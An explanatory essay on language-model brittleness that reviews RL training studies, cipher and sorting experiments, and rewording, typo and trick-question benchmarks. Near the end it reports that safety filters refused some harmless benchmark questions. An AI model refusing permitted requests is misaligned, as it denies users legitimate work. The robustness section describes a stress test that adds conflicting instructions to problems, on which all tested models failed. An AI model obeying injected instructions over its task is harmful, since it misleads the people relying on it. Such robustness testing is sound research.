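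The rise doesn't prove that skill carried over from mathematics. Developers may have trained their models directly on design and office tasks, using people or other models as graders, and a program can check parts of a freelance project, such as whether a file opens or a video has the right length. The index mostly doesn't test brittleness, because nobody rewrites each brief in several equivalent ways to see whether the agent still succeeds. Fable 5.2 also fell short on 58.7% of the projects.

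### New ability or greater reliability

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches models anything new, even in mathematics. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained this way with the base models they were trained from. They plotted pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, for k from 1 up to the hundreds. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models caught up as k grew and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

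A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of nine problems and no chance of solving a tenth, while the trained model has a 90% chance of solving each of seven of the ten and no chance of solving the other three.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9% | 90% |
| Trained model | 63% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it solves fewer of the problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Training can cause such losses because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one, so making the rewarded attempts more probable makes others less probable. Those others may include an unusual approach that would have solved a different problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly helps a model find solutions the base model could already reach.

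*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), gives this reading some odd support. They trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out habits the model already had. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so the result is more a reason for caution about experiments on Qwen models than a general finding about training.

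Several groups have disputed the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. One problem is that a model can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found that most of these problems had at least one sound solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a second language model judged its working correct, so their result depends on the accuracy of that model's judgement. On two years of the examination, the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model at up to 1,024 attempts.

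In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of problems. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt, although on some mathematics tests its pass@k at high k stayed flat or fell. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented operations on strings of letters so that pretraining could not have covered them. They first taught a model the single operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained two together. The model went on to solve longer chains it had not practised. Further training on correct worked examples of the two-step chains did not have this effect.

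The two sets of findings are compatible, and the update rule may explain why. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing directly from that problem. Learning from problems it solves occasionally may bring slightly harder ones within reach. Brief training on a narrow set of problems would then mostly improve reliability, while long training on problems of increasing difficulty could add new abilities. These experiments used small open models, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to the much larger models behind the 2026 theorems.

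Even on the pessimistic reading, in which further training teaches a model nothing new, training can reduce brittleness. A brittle model can often solve a problem, but not every time or in every wording. Raising its success rate from 10% to 90% would give users most of what they want. However, the model may no longer solve some problems that it used to solve only rarely.

### What would count against the view

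Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tested Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks the failures have already changed in kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". When asked to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model did work that Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and checks found no major factual errors. But the first version was dull, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the notes on the poems' rhythm ignored what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each fault within minutes of being told, but it had not noticed any of them itself.

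One person's trials are a poor way to detect rare errors, and the same model failed about a quarter of the groups of easy questions in Google DeepMind's test. If Mollick is broadly right, simple errors have become rarer, as this view predicts, but the remaining faults are in taste and judgement, where no program can supply the reward for training.

The view is hard to disprove because its supporters can always say that a failing model needs more training, just as Kambhampati can always call an improvement better retrieval. A fair test would apply the same rewording method to new problems with each generation of models. If accuracy on the original wording kept rising over several generations but the drop in accuracy from rewording stayed the same, even though developers had trained on reworded problems, that would be strong evidence that training teaches phrasings. Results would also count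 against the view if scores on benchmarks like the Remote Labor Index levelled off while mathematics and coding continued to improve, since the gains would then be limited to tasks that a program can check.

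## The view that success and failure follow the training data

On the third view, the statistics of the training text predict where a model will succeed or fail. Its success should depend on how many examples of the task the text contains and how closely the right answer resembles ordinary writing, not on how easy the problem seems to people.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out the view most fully. It proposes studying a language model as biologists study an animal, by asking what problem shaped it. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Autoregression, the prediction of each next word from the words before it, shaped language models. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected to find traces of it, the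 "embers" of their title, even in tasks where the probability of a piece of text should not matter. They claim that some tasks and answers are harder for models than others, but that none is impossible.

### An answer's fit and its prior

The argument uses Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability. For a given question,

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the prior, in this case the probability of the answer as a piece of text. The factor before it measures how well the answer fits the question.

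McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "goat" into "tbng". Only one sentence can have produced a given coded message, so that sentence has a fit of 1 and every other sentence has a fit of 0. The prior should then make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are imperfect and it rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so wrong answers keep a little fit, and a high prior can compensate for how low it is. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it performed this calculation, not that it does perform it.

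In an invented example, a rot-13 message decodes to "We rowed the goat across the lake." Changing one letter gives "We rowed the boat across the lake", which we assume is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text. We can then give the goat sentence a prior of 1 and the boat sentence a prior of 1,000, and multiply each prior by the sentence's fit.

| How well the model knows the cipher | Fit of "goat" | Fit of "boat" | Score of "goat" | Score of "boat" | Chance of "goat" |
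|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Well | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Roughly | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |

In the last row, the model scores the right sentence as fitting 250 times better than the wrong one, but still usually outputs the wrong one. The table also shows why a prior causes more errors on tasks the model has learned poorly.

### Breaking codes with GPT-4

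McCoy and colleagues varied the prior by writing rot-13 messages that decode to sentences of different probability. Some were ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" In others they replaced several words with unlikely ones, and in the least probable set they also shuffled the words. Decoding takes the same steps for every sentence, but GPT-4 got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and only 13% of the shuffled ones.

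They also predicted which mistakes the models would make. They changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but unlikely one, such as "own" to "owl" in "of their own", and expected the models to put the usual word back. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did this more often than they gave the correct sentence.

Another set of tests varied how common the cipher is. People on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious example for explaining the idea. On ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% on a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would be unlikely to fail at a shift of 2.

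The errors on rare ciphers were consistent with the formula. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's wrong answers were mostly close to the right ones. With a shift of 10, they were often famous lines unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". These lines have a very high prior probability, and GPT-4 could not decode the cipher well enough to rule them out.

The most convincing comparison uses rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 had 51% accuracy when decoding into ordinary English but 21% when encoding it. The difficulty of the operation can't explain this difference, but the probability of the output can, because ordinary English is more probable than coded text.

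Frequency mattered in simpler tasks too. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%.

In most of these experiments the models had to answer immediately. When McCoy and colleagues let them work through the ciphers step by step, the models decoded more accurately, but the same pattern remained. This left open whether training a model to reason would remove the pattern.

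### What changed with o1

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview and found that the answer's probability still affected performance. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than GPT-4 on both kinds of sentence, but its accuracy differed between them by 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

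On the original tests, o1 did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. When asked to form a word from the second letters of a list of words, a rare variant of making an acronym, GPT-4 had scored 3%, while o1 scored 99.9%. Scores near 100% can hide differences in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It decoded text shifted by 12 or 13 letters about equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did worse on the rarer shift of 12 when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones.

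These results partly support the view that further training removes brittleness, because training o1 to reason made several rare tasks almost as easy as common ones. In terms of the formula, the training seems to have improved the model's estimate of fit while leaving a strong prior in place. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the prior could affect each step of the model's chain of thought, or how the model chooses between several lines of thought.

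o1 dates from 2024, and both effects have probably weakened since. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, lost little when Corrêa and colleagues disguised planning problems with random strings. The disguise makes the task unfamiliar and also makes the correct plan a very improbable piece of text, so a model with o1's sensitivity to probability should have lost more.

### Numbers and procedures in the pretraining text

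OpenAI does not publish its training data, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from public collections of web text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, had avoided this problem by testing small open models whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text, gave the models simple sums, and calculated

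gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The largest model, GPT-J, had six billion weights. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% of multiplications right when one number was below 100 and the other was at most 50. The gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers was 78 percentage points. On addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the training text.

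Part of this gap may arise because frequent numbers tend to be small or round, which makes the arithmetic easier regardless of training data. Anyone would find 10 × 37 easier than 83 × 37. This explanation is less plausible for the counting tests in *Embers of Autoregression*. McCoy and colleagues compared lists whose length was a common number, such as 30, with lists one or two items longer or shorter. The models were much more accurate when the total was a common number, even though a round total doesn't make a list easier to count.

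*Pythia* (2023), a study of open models of several sizes, found that the link between accuracy and frequency in the training data emerged only in the larger models, so increasing size did not remove it at the time. o1's success with nine-digit numbers suggests that later training has largely removed it, at least for short sums. The result of Razeghi and colleagues is now mainly evidence about how small pretrained models did arithmetic in 2022.

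Researchers can also study the effect of training data by starting from a model's answer and looking for the documents that influenced it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues traced answers to reasoning questions back to pretraining documents that demonstrate a procedure, rather than to documents that contain the answer. For a sum, such a document might be a web page that works through another sum of the same type.

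This finding makes the third view more plausible, because it explains how a model can depend heavily on its training data and still solve new problems. It also suggests that researchers should count examples of a method in the training data, as well as particular numbers or words. The cipher results fit this idea, because GPT-4 could decode encoded sentences it had probably never seen, but only with shifts that were likely to be common in its training text.

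### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle is a useful test case because its training data are completely known. Bhatia chose a million starting boards at random, solved each one with a conventional algorithm, and trained a GPT-style model from scratch on only the solutions, written as sentences that end in a full stop.

The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played. It could not have memorised them, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

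Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from its solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. Given a board that was already solved, it should have written the full stop at once, but it again made a few moves and lost. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This happened because Bhatia chose the training boards at random. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so the million training boards probably included very few or none. Every training solution passed through nearly solved positions, but only after a long list of moves. The model had presumably learned to finish a long solution, which didn't help when it started from a nearly solved board.

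This case gives some support to each of the three views. As critics would say, the model had no rule that worked on every board. As those who favour more training would expect, adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix the fault. But only someone who considered how the data were sampled could have predicted that the model would fail on the easiest boards. Commercial models train on far more varied material, including easy and hard versions of most common tasks, so their gaps should be smaller and much harder to find.

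### Context-directed extrapolation

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) offer a broader account in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that merely produce likely sequences of words. As a counterexample, the paper gives the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". The usual continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, but a model will answer 12, because each example adds an extra 1. The paper calls this "context-directed extrapolation", in which the prompt determines which patterns from training are relevant and the model extends them to the new case. A pretrained model needs examples in the prompt to do this, but after post-training an instruction is enough.

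They also cite evidence that the training data limit this ability. For instance, models can continue a repeated pattern of random tokens, but they do this less well when those tokens were rare in pretraining. Models also do worse on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from this than McCoy and colleagues do. Using a scale from educational research, they argue that models can "remember" and "understand" but cannot "apply", which includes using existing knowledge to solve a new kind of problem. They think reasoning models work in fundamentally the same way, and that more training will not extend these abilities indefinitely.

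The mathematics of 2026 makes the proposed limit very hard to defend, since proving the Riemann hypothesis with known number theory looks like a clear case of "applying" knowledge. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues could call the proof an extrapolation too, but we could then no longer use the word to describe what models can't do. Their more modest claim, that the prompt selects among patterns learned in training, doesn't depend on the limit.

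### Predictions made in advance

Blaming the training data can seem too easy, because whenever a model fails, someone can find a way in which the question was unusual, and outsiders can't check this against data that companies keep secret. *Embers of Autoregression* contains an example. In the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, rot-13 was by far the most common shift cipher, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They had not predicted this, and suggested afterwards that GPT-4's training data might contain a different mix of documents, which may be true.

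They did, however, derive their main predictions from the training objective before running the tests, and some were quite specific, such as that "owl" would become "own". They also predicted that the output's probability would matter more than the input's, because the prior can influence an answer whenever the model is unsure, whereas a rare input should matter only if the model needs to have learned something about that particular input. The results mostly matched the predictions. Every test that varied the output's probability showed an effect, while most that varied the input's showed little or none. There were small exceptions, such as GPT-4 counting rare characters slightly better than common ones.

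The view can be tested, but it predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. It did not imply that scores on second-letter acronyms would rise from GPT-4's 3% to o1's 99.9% in a little over a year. For a stricter test, researchers could count how often various tasks and answers occur in an open model's training data, then publish a list of expected failures before running the model.

### How the same error produces bias

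In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues trace social bias and unreliable shortcuts in reasoning to the same source, the distribution of the training text. The formula shows how the two are related. Suppose again that the training text continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" nine times as often as with "he". A story then mentions that the nurse is a father of two, which should settle the choice of pronoun. If the model treats this as making "he" only five times as likely, the scores are 9 for "she" and 5 for "he", so "she" still has a 64% probability. As in the goat and boat example, the prior outweighs the details in the text. A model makes the same kind of error when it ignores a stated premise because the premise contradicts a familiar fact.

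Better reasoning would correct the mistake about the father, because the story contains the evidence and the model gave it too little weight. It would not help with a story that gives no clue to the nurse's gender, because the model can then rely only on its prior. Changing the prior requires different training data or further training on how to write when the text does not specify gender.

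## Does a correct answer survive a change of wording?

Someone who knows how to solve a problem should still solve it when the names change, a word is misspelt or an irrelevant remark is added. Critics expect such changes to keep causing failures, while supporters of further training expect the failures to fade. Those who attribute the failures to training data expect them to cluster on rare wordings and numbers.

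### Templates and irrelevant clauses

The best-known early test is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same test. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions than on the originals. Scores also varied between versions, and Google's small Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst.

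Chance could explain that spread. If a model answers a fraction p of questions correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 4 points when p is 0.8. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 18 points. A gap of 12 points is therefore no evidence that changing names and numbers affects the model's answers. The lower average on new versions is stronger evidence, but the original questions are only one set of 100, and the score on one set can easily be 4 points too high by chance.

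Contamination is another possible cause of the drop, because GSM8K had been public since 2021. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites retests on uncontaminated problems as evidence that part of the drop came from memorisation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' other experiment holds up better. They added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Models often subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5 points, far more than chance would produce. School problems rarely contain a number to ignore, so the result fits the data view well. It was also reasonable evidence that the models of 2024 were pattern matching.

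Golsefid reused the same 100 problems with newer models and a wider set of changes. Six kinds of change don't affect the correct answer: paraphrase, spelling noise, reformatting, irrelevant sentences, extra padding and conflicting instructions. Each has five levels of severity. A seventh kind makes the question unanswerable, for instance by adding an impossible premise. After automatic checks removed faulty items, Golsefid gave the remaining 4,473 tests to four models.

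The stronger models performed well despite superficial changes to a question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant sentences and padding well, while GPT-4o mini failed on them. All four models did badly when given conflicting instructions, such as an added line telling them to use the wrong operation. This weakness differs from brittleness about wording because it concerns whose instructions the model follows.

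Golsefid counts a model as having broken down at its "collapse point", the lowest severity at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on unchanged problems. A model that starts at 95% can therefore drop 19 points, to 76%, without collapsing. The study shows that irrelevant remarks no longer ruin the better models' arithmetic, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. Even the better models lost some accuracy when the problems changed.

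### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Another test from 2024 uses one short problem. Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He has Alice's six sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is 7. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, and the number of brothers doesn't matter.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), the journal version of the study, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues gave a range of models four versions of this problem that differed only in their numbers, none above 7. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and wrong almost every time on another. They gave it each version 60 times, so chance cannot explain the difference. Its average of 48% does not show this variation. GPT-4o had the best average, 59%, and most models were well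 below 40%.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models had misread the family or added wrong by keeping the first sentence of the problem and changing the question. The new question was how many girls there are in total, which requires the same sum and has the same answer. Models that scored near zero on the original problem mostly got this right, and the large swings in accuracy between versions disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers and add one, but they were unreliable at seeing the family from the brother's perspective.

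The design has the opposite weakness to GSM-Symbolic. We can learn a lot about one problem from many attempts at it, but little about other problems, and Nezhurina and colleagues name this lack of variety as a key limitation. They also chose a problem on which models fail.

They read the swings as a failure to generalise. The data view offers a more specific explanation, that some combinations of small numbers may make the wrong answer look more natural than others do. Nobody seems to have done the obvious check of counting how often each combination occurs in training text.

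Nezhurina and colleagues found suggestive evidence of contamination. The problem became public in May 2024. In June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved all four versions nearly every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related problem that included both Alice and Bob and had not yet been published. To test whether leaked examples could produce this pattern, the researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still failed the related problem.

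Leaked examples can produce the pattern, but that doesn't prove they did in Claude's case. A month is very little time for a new puzzle to get into pretraining data, though post-training is easier to change late in development. Claude may also have learned from older riddles about brothers and sisters. The small model learned the template it was trained on but not the method, so more training doesn't necessarily remove brittleness.

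Reasoning models did better than conventional ones. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, whereas the largest conventional models stayed below 20% across this and two harder versions. R1's accuracy still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. Scores on hard mathematics did not reliably predict scores on these problems. A 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's output got 73% on a competition for strong high-school students but 0.3% on the friends problem. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on the three versions and their accuracy varied little, although Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out contamination of the training data.

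Short trick questions have since become a much weaker argument against models. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, based on nine people. The SimpleBench team used to claim on its website that this was higher than every model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but has now crossed that claim out.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

Many of the questions people ask chatbots contain typing errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in eight existing tests in four ways: they altered words with typing errors or stray spaces, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, added material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question. By their check, 99.8% of the changed questions kept all the information needed for the answer.

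The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
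| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that leading commercial models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. That is fair for altered words, but their figures show a large improvement for padding and added material, which supports the view that further training removes brittleness. The figures also lean towards the worst case, because taking the most harmful of several changes gives a drop even when the differences between them are only noise.

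They also estimate how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the wording. Write 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the fraction of versions of question i that the model gets right. Then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is large when a model always answers some questions correctly and always gets others wrong. The second is large when rewording a question changes whether the model answers it correctly. For some models, the second term made up as much as half of the total.

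Wording can account for half of the variance even when it makes no difference on two questions in three. Suppose a model is always right on 64% of questions, always wrong on 4%, and right on half of the versions of the other 32%. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The part due to wording is 0.32 × 0.25, or 0.08, which is half of the total. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the changes they count may come from a model giving different answers to identical text. They therefore treat their figure as an upper limit.

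In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied typing errors alone. They altered a tenth of the words in a question, either by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know". They used GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense.

Fillers barely lowered accuracy, but misspelled words lowered it a lot, most of all in arithmetic. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems and 84.0% with fillers, but 70.6% with keyboard errors and 56.9% with swapped letters.

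The most surprising result is that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning on than with it off. Keyboard errors lowered its average over the four tests from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning, a loss of 9.3 points, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning, a loss of 14.7 points. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 points with it. This is surprising because a model with time to think might be expected to work out that "expkains" means "explains". A long chain of thought may sometimes build on a misreading that would not have affected a quick answer, but this is a guess.

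Zhu and colleagues attribute the errors to tokenization, because a misspelt word is split into several unusual fragments instead of its usual token. They tried to separate this effect from that of the added length by testing Llama 3.1 8B on 500 GSM8K problems. Accuracy was 69.4% on clean text, 66.2% with harmless padding and 64.2% with keyboard errors that added the same number of tokens. That 2-point difference is small for 500 problems, and swapped letters, which broke up the words just as much, left accuracy at 68.2%. In the main experiment, the same model had scored only 42.0% with the same rate of swaps. A regression over 4,160 examples supports their explanation better, because edits that broke up the tokens more turned right answers into wrong ones more often.

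The losses from misspelt words seem real, but the largest figures probably overstate them because some typing errors may change the problem itself. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. If swapping two digits turns 48 pencils into 84, even a careful person would give the "wrong" answer. Romanou and colleagues had people check that their typing errors left the question answerable, and they found smaller losses.

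Typing errors are not a clean test of any of the three views. A model with a sound method can still fail because it misread the question, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about whether models reason. The drop does fit the data view, since models learn less about fragments that are rare in their training data. GPT-5.4's results suggest that training a model to reason does not necessarily make it better at reading the question.

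### Four versions and four attempts

Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, covers both rewording and repetition. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question (the seed) and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. The task stays the same, though the right answer may change. More than half of the families involve pictures.

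Kelly and colleagues wrote the seeds themselves so that no model could have seen them. A seed had to be simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. It also had to cause at least one error in four attempts by each of five models from early 2026, counted across all twenty attempts. To limit later contamination, they have published only 112 of the prompts.

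Eighteen models each answered every prompt six times. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The same five averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, the all-or-nothing score for whole families.

Requiring four successes on each of four prompts was bound to lower the scores. Kelly and colleagues define a family's score as the product of the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, so a model's score can be compared with two expected values. If every attempt were independent, the score would be the model's single-attempt accuracy to the power of 16. If attempts at the same prompt could be correlated but the four prompts were independent, it would be the model's average pass^4 for single prompts to the power of 4.

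| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts independent | Only the four prompts independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 60% | 83% | 85.8% |

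The models do much better than they would if their errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated in a few prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. It has a 97.8% chance of succeeding on a prompt in one attempt and a 97.9% chance of succeeding at least once in four, so it must fail about 11 of the 544 prompts almost every time and get nearly all the rest right.

However, a model that failed one prompt usually solved the others in its family. The actual scores are only two or three points above those in the fourth column. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four prompts, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts. A model that lacked the skill would fail several prompts in a family, so these models have the skill, and something about one particular version causes the errors.

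This is brittleness as defined at the start, and the best models of late 2026 still show it. Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts drew 11 wrong answers in total. The data view would predict shared failures, since all the companies train on much the same web.

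They could also mean that some variants are harder. Kelly and colleagues checked that the task stayed the same, but rearranging the objects in a picture may hide one behind another, and hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures they analysed. About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction, or by miscounting.

The families without pictures are therefore better evidence about the effect of wording. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on family pass^4 for these families, compared with 64% to 89% for families with pictures. More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. More reasoning therefore makes answers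 steadier on clean text, although it made GPT-5.4's answers less steady on misspelt text.

A few of the failures don't reflect a lack of ability, because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some harmless questions and each refusal counts as an error. Excluding these and other unanswered attempts would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

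Kelly and colleagues state that they kept only questions that a model had already answered incorrectly, so none of these percentages estimates how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions.

An invented example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose a model errs once in 100 attempts on 95% of easy questions, and once in five on the other 5%. Its overall error rate is about 2%. The five test models together made 20 attempts at each seed, so suppose we keep only the questions that produce at least one error in 20 attempts. About 18% of the easier questions and 99% of the harder ones pass this filter, which raises the harder ones from 5% of the set to 22%. The error rate on the remaining questions is 5.2%, more than two and a half times the true rate.

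The real effect may be smaller or larger. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had collected the questions, so the questions were not chosen based on those models' errors, though newer models probably share some weaknesses with older ones. However, every variant also had to make a model fail, and when the researchers cut each family from five prompts to four, they usually dropped the variant that models found easiest.

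Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate seed only if at least three of four people solved it with only pen and paper. Human accuracy was 80.3% on all the candidates and 90.8% on the seeds they kept. The top five models therefore beat a single unaided person on single attempts, even though the questions were selected to be easy for people and hard for models.

Nobody measured how often people would answer every question in a family correctly. A person who erred at random 9.2% of the time would have about a 21% chance of getting all 16 right. People would probably do better than that, because some are more careful than others and some questions are harder. Even so, an 85.8% pass rate is not obviously below what people would manage.

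People and models fail on different kinds of task. The people did worst on mathematics, rule-following and reasoning, and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. Model failures look absurd partly because they occur on tasks where people rarely err, and partly because small human mistakes, such as leaving a letter out of a list, don't surprise anyone.

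### Separating wording from luck

Results since 2024 count against the strong form of the pattern-matching view, which holds that models have no method at all. If that were true, recent models should not be able to ignore the irrelevant sentences that caused errors in earlier ones, or solve three out of four problems in a family of related problems on every attempt. Further training has clearly reduced brittleness on text. The data view best explains where the remaining failures occur, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody has compared the failures with the training text.

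A better test would start from easy text questions drawn at random, with no filter for difficulty. Researchers would write eight equivalent wordings of each question, check with people that all eight are equally clear, and ask a model each wording ten times. With 200 questions, that comes to 16,000 answers per model, about five times as many as Kelly and colleagues collected. Repeating each wording would separate its effect from luck, which Brittlebench could not do. If the model's training text is public, the researchers could also measure how common each wording's phrasing is in that text and use this to predict which wordings will fail.

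If differences in wording then had no more effect than chance, that model would no longer be brittle about wording, though its reasoning could still be questioned. If some wordings failed consistently and were the ones predicted to fail, the data view would have the direct support it now lacks. The strongest evidence for the critics would be consistent failures that were unrelated to frequency and recurred on fresh questions in each new generation of models.

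## Does a model follow the premises it is given or the answer it remembers?

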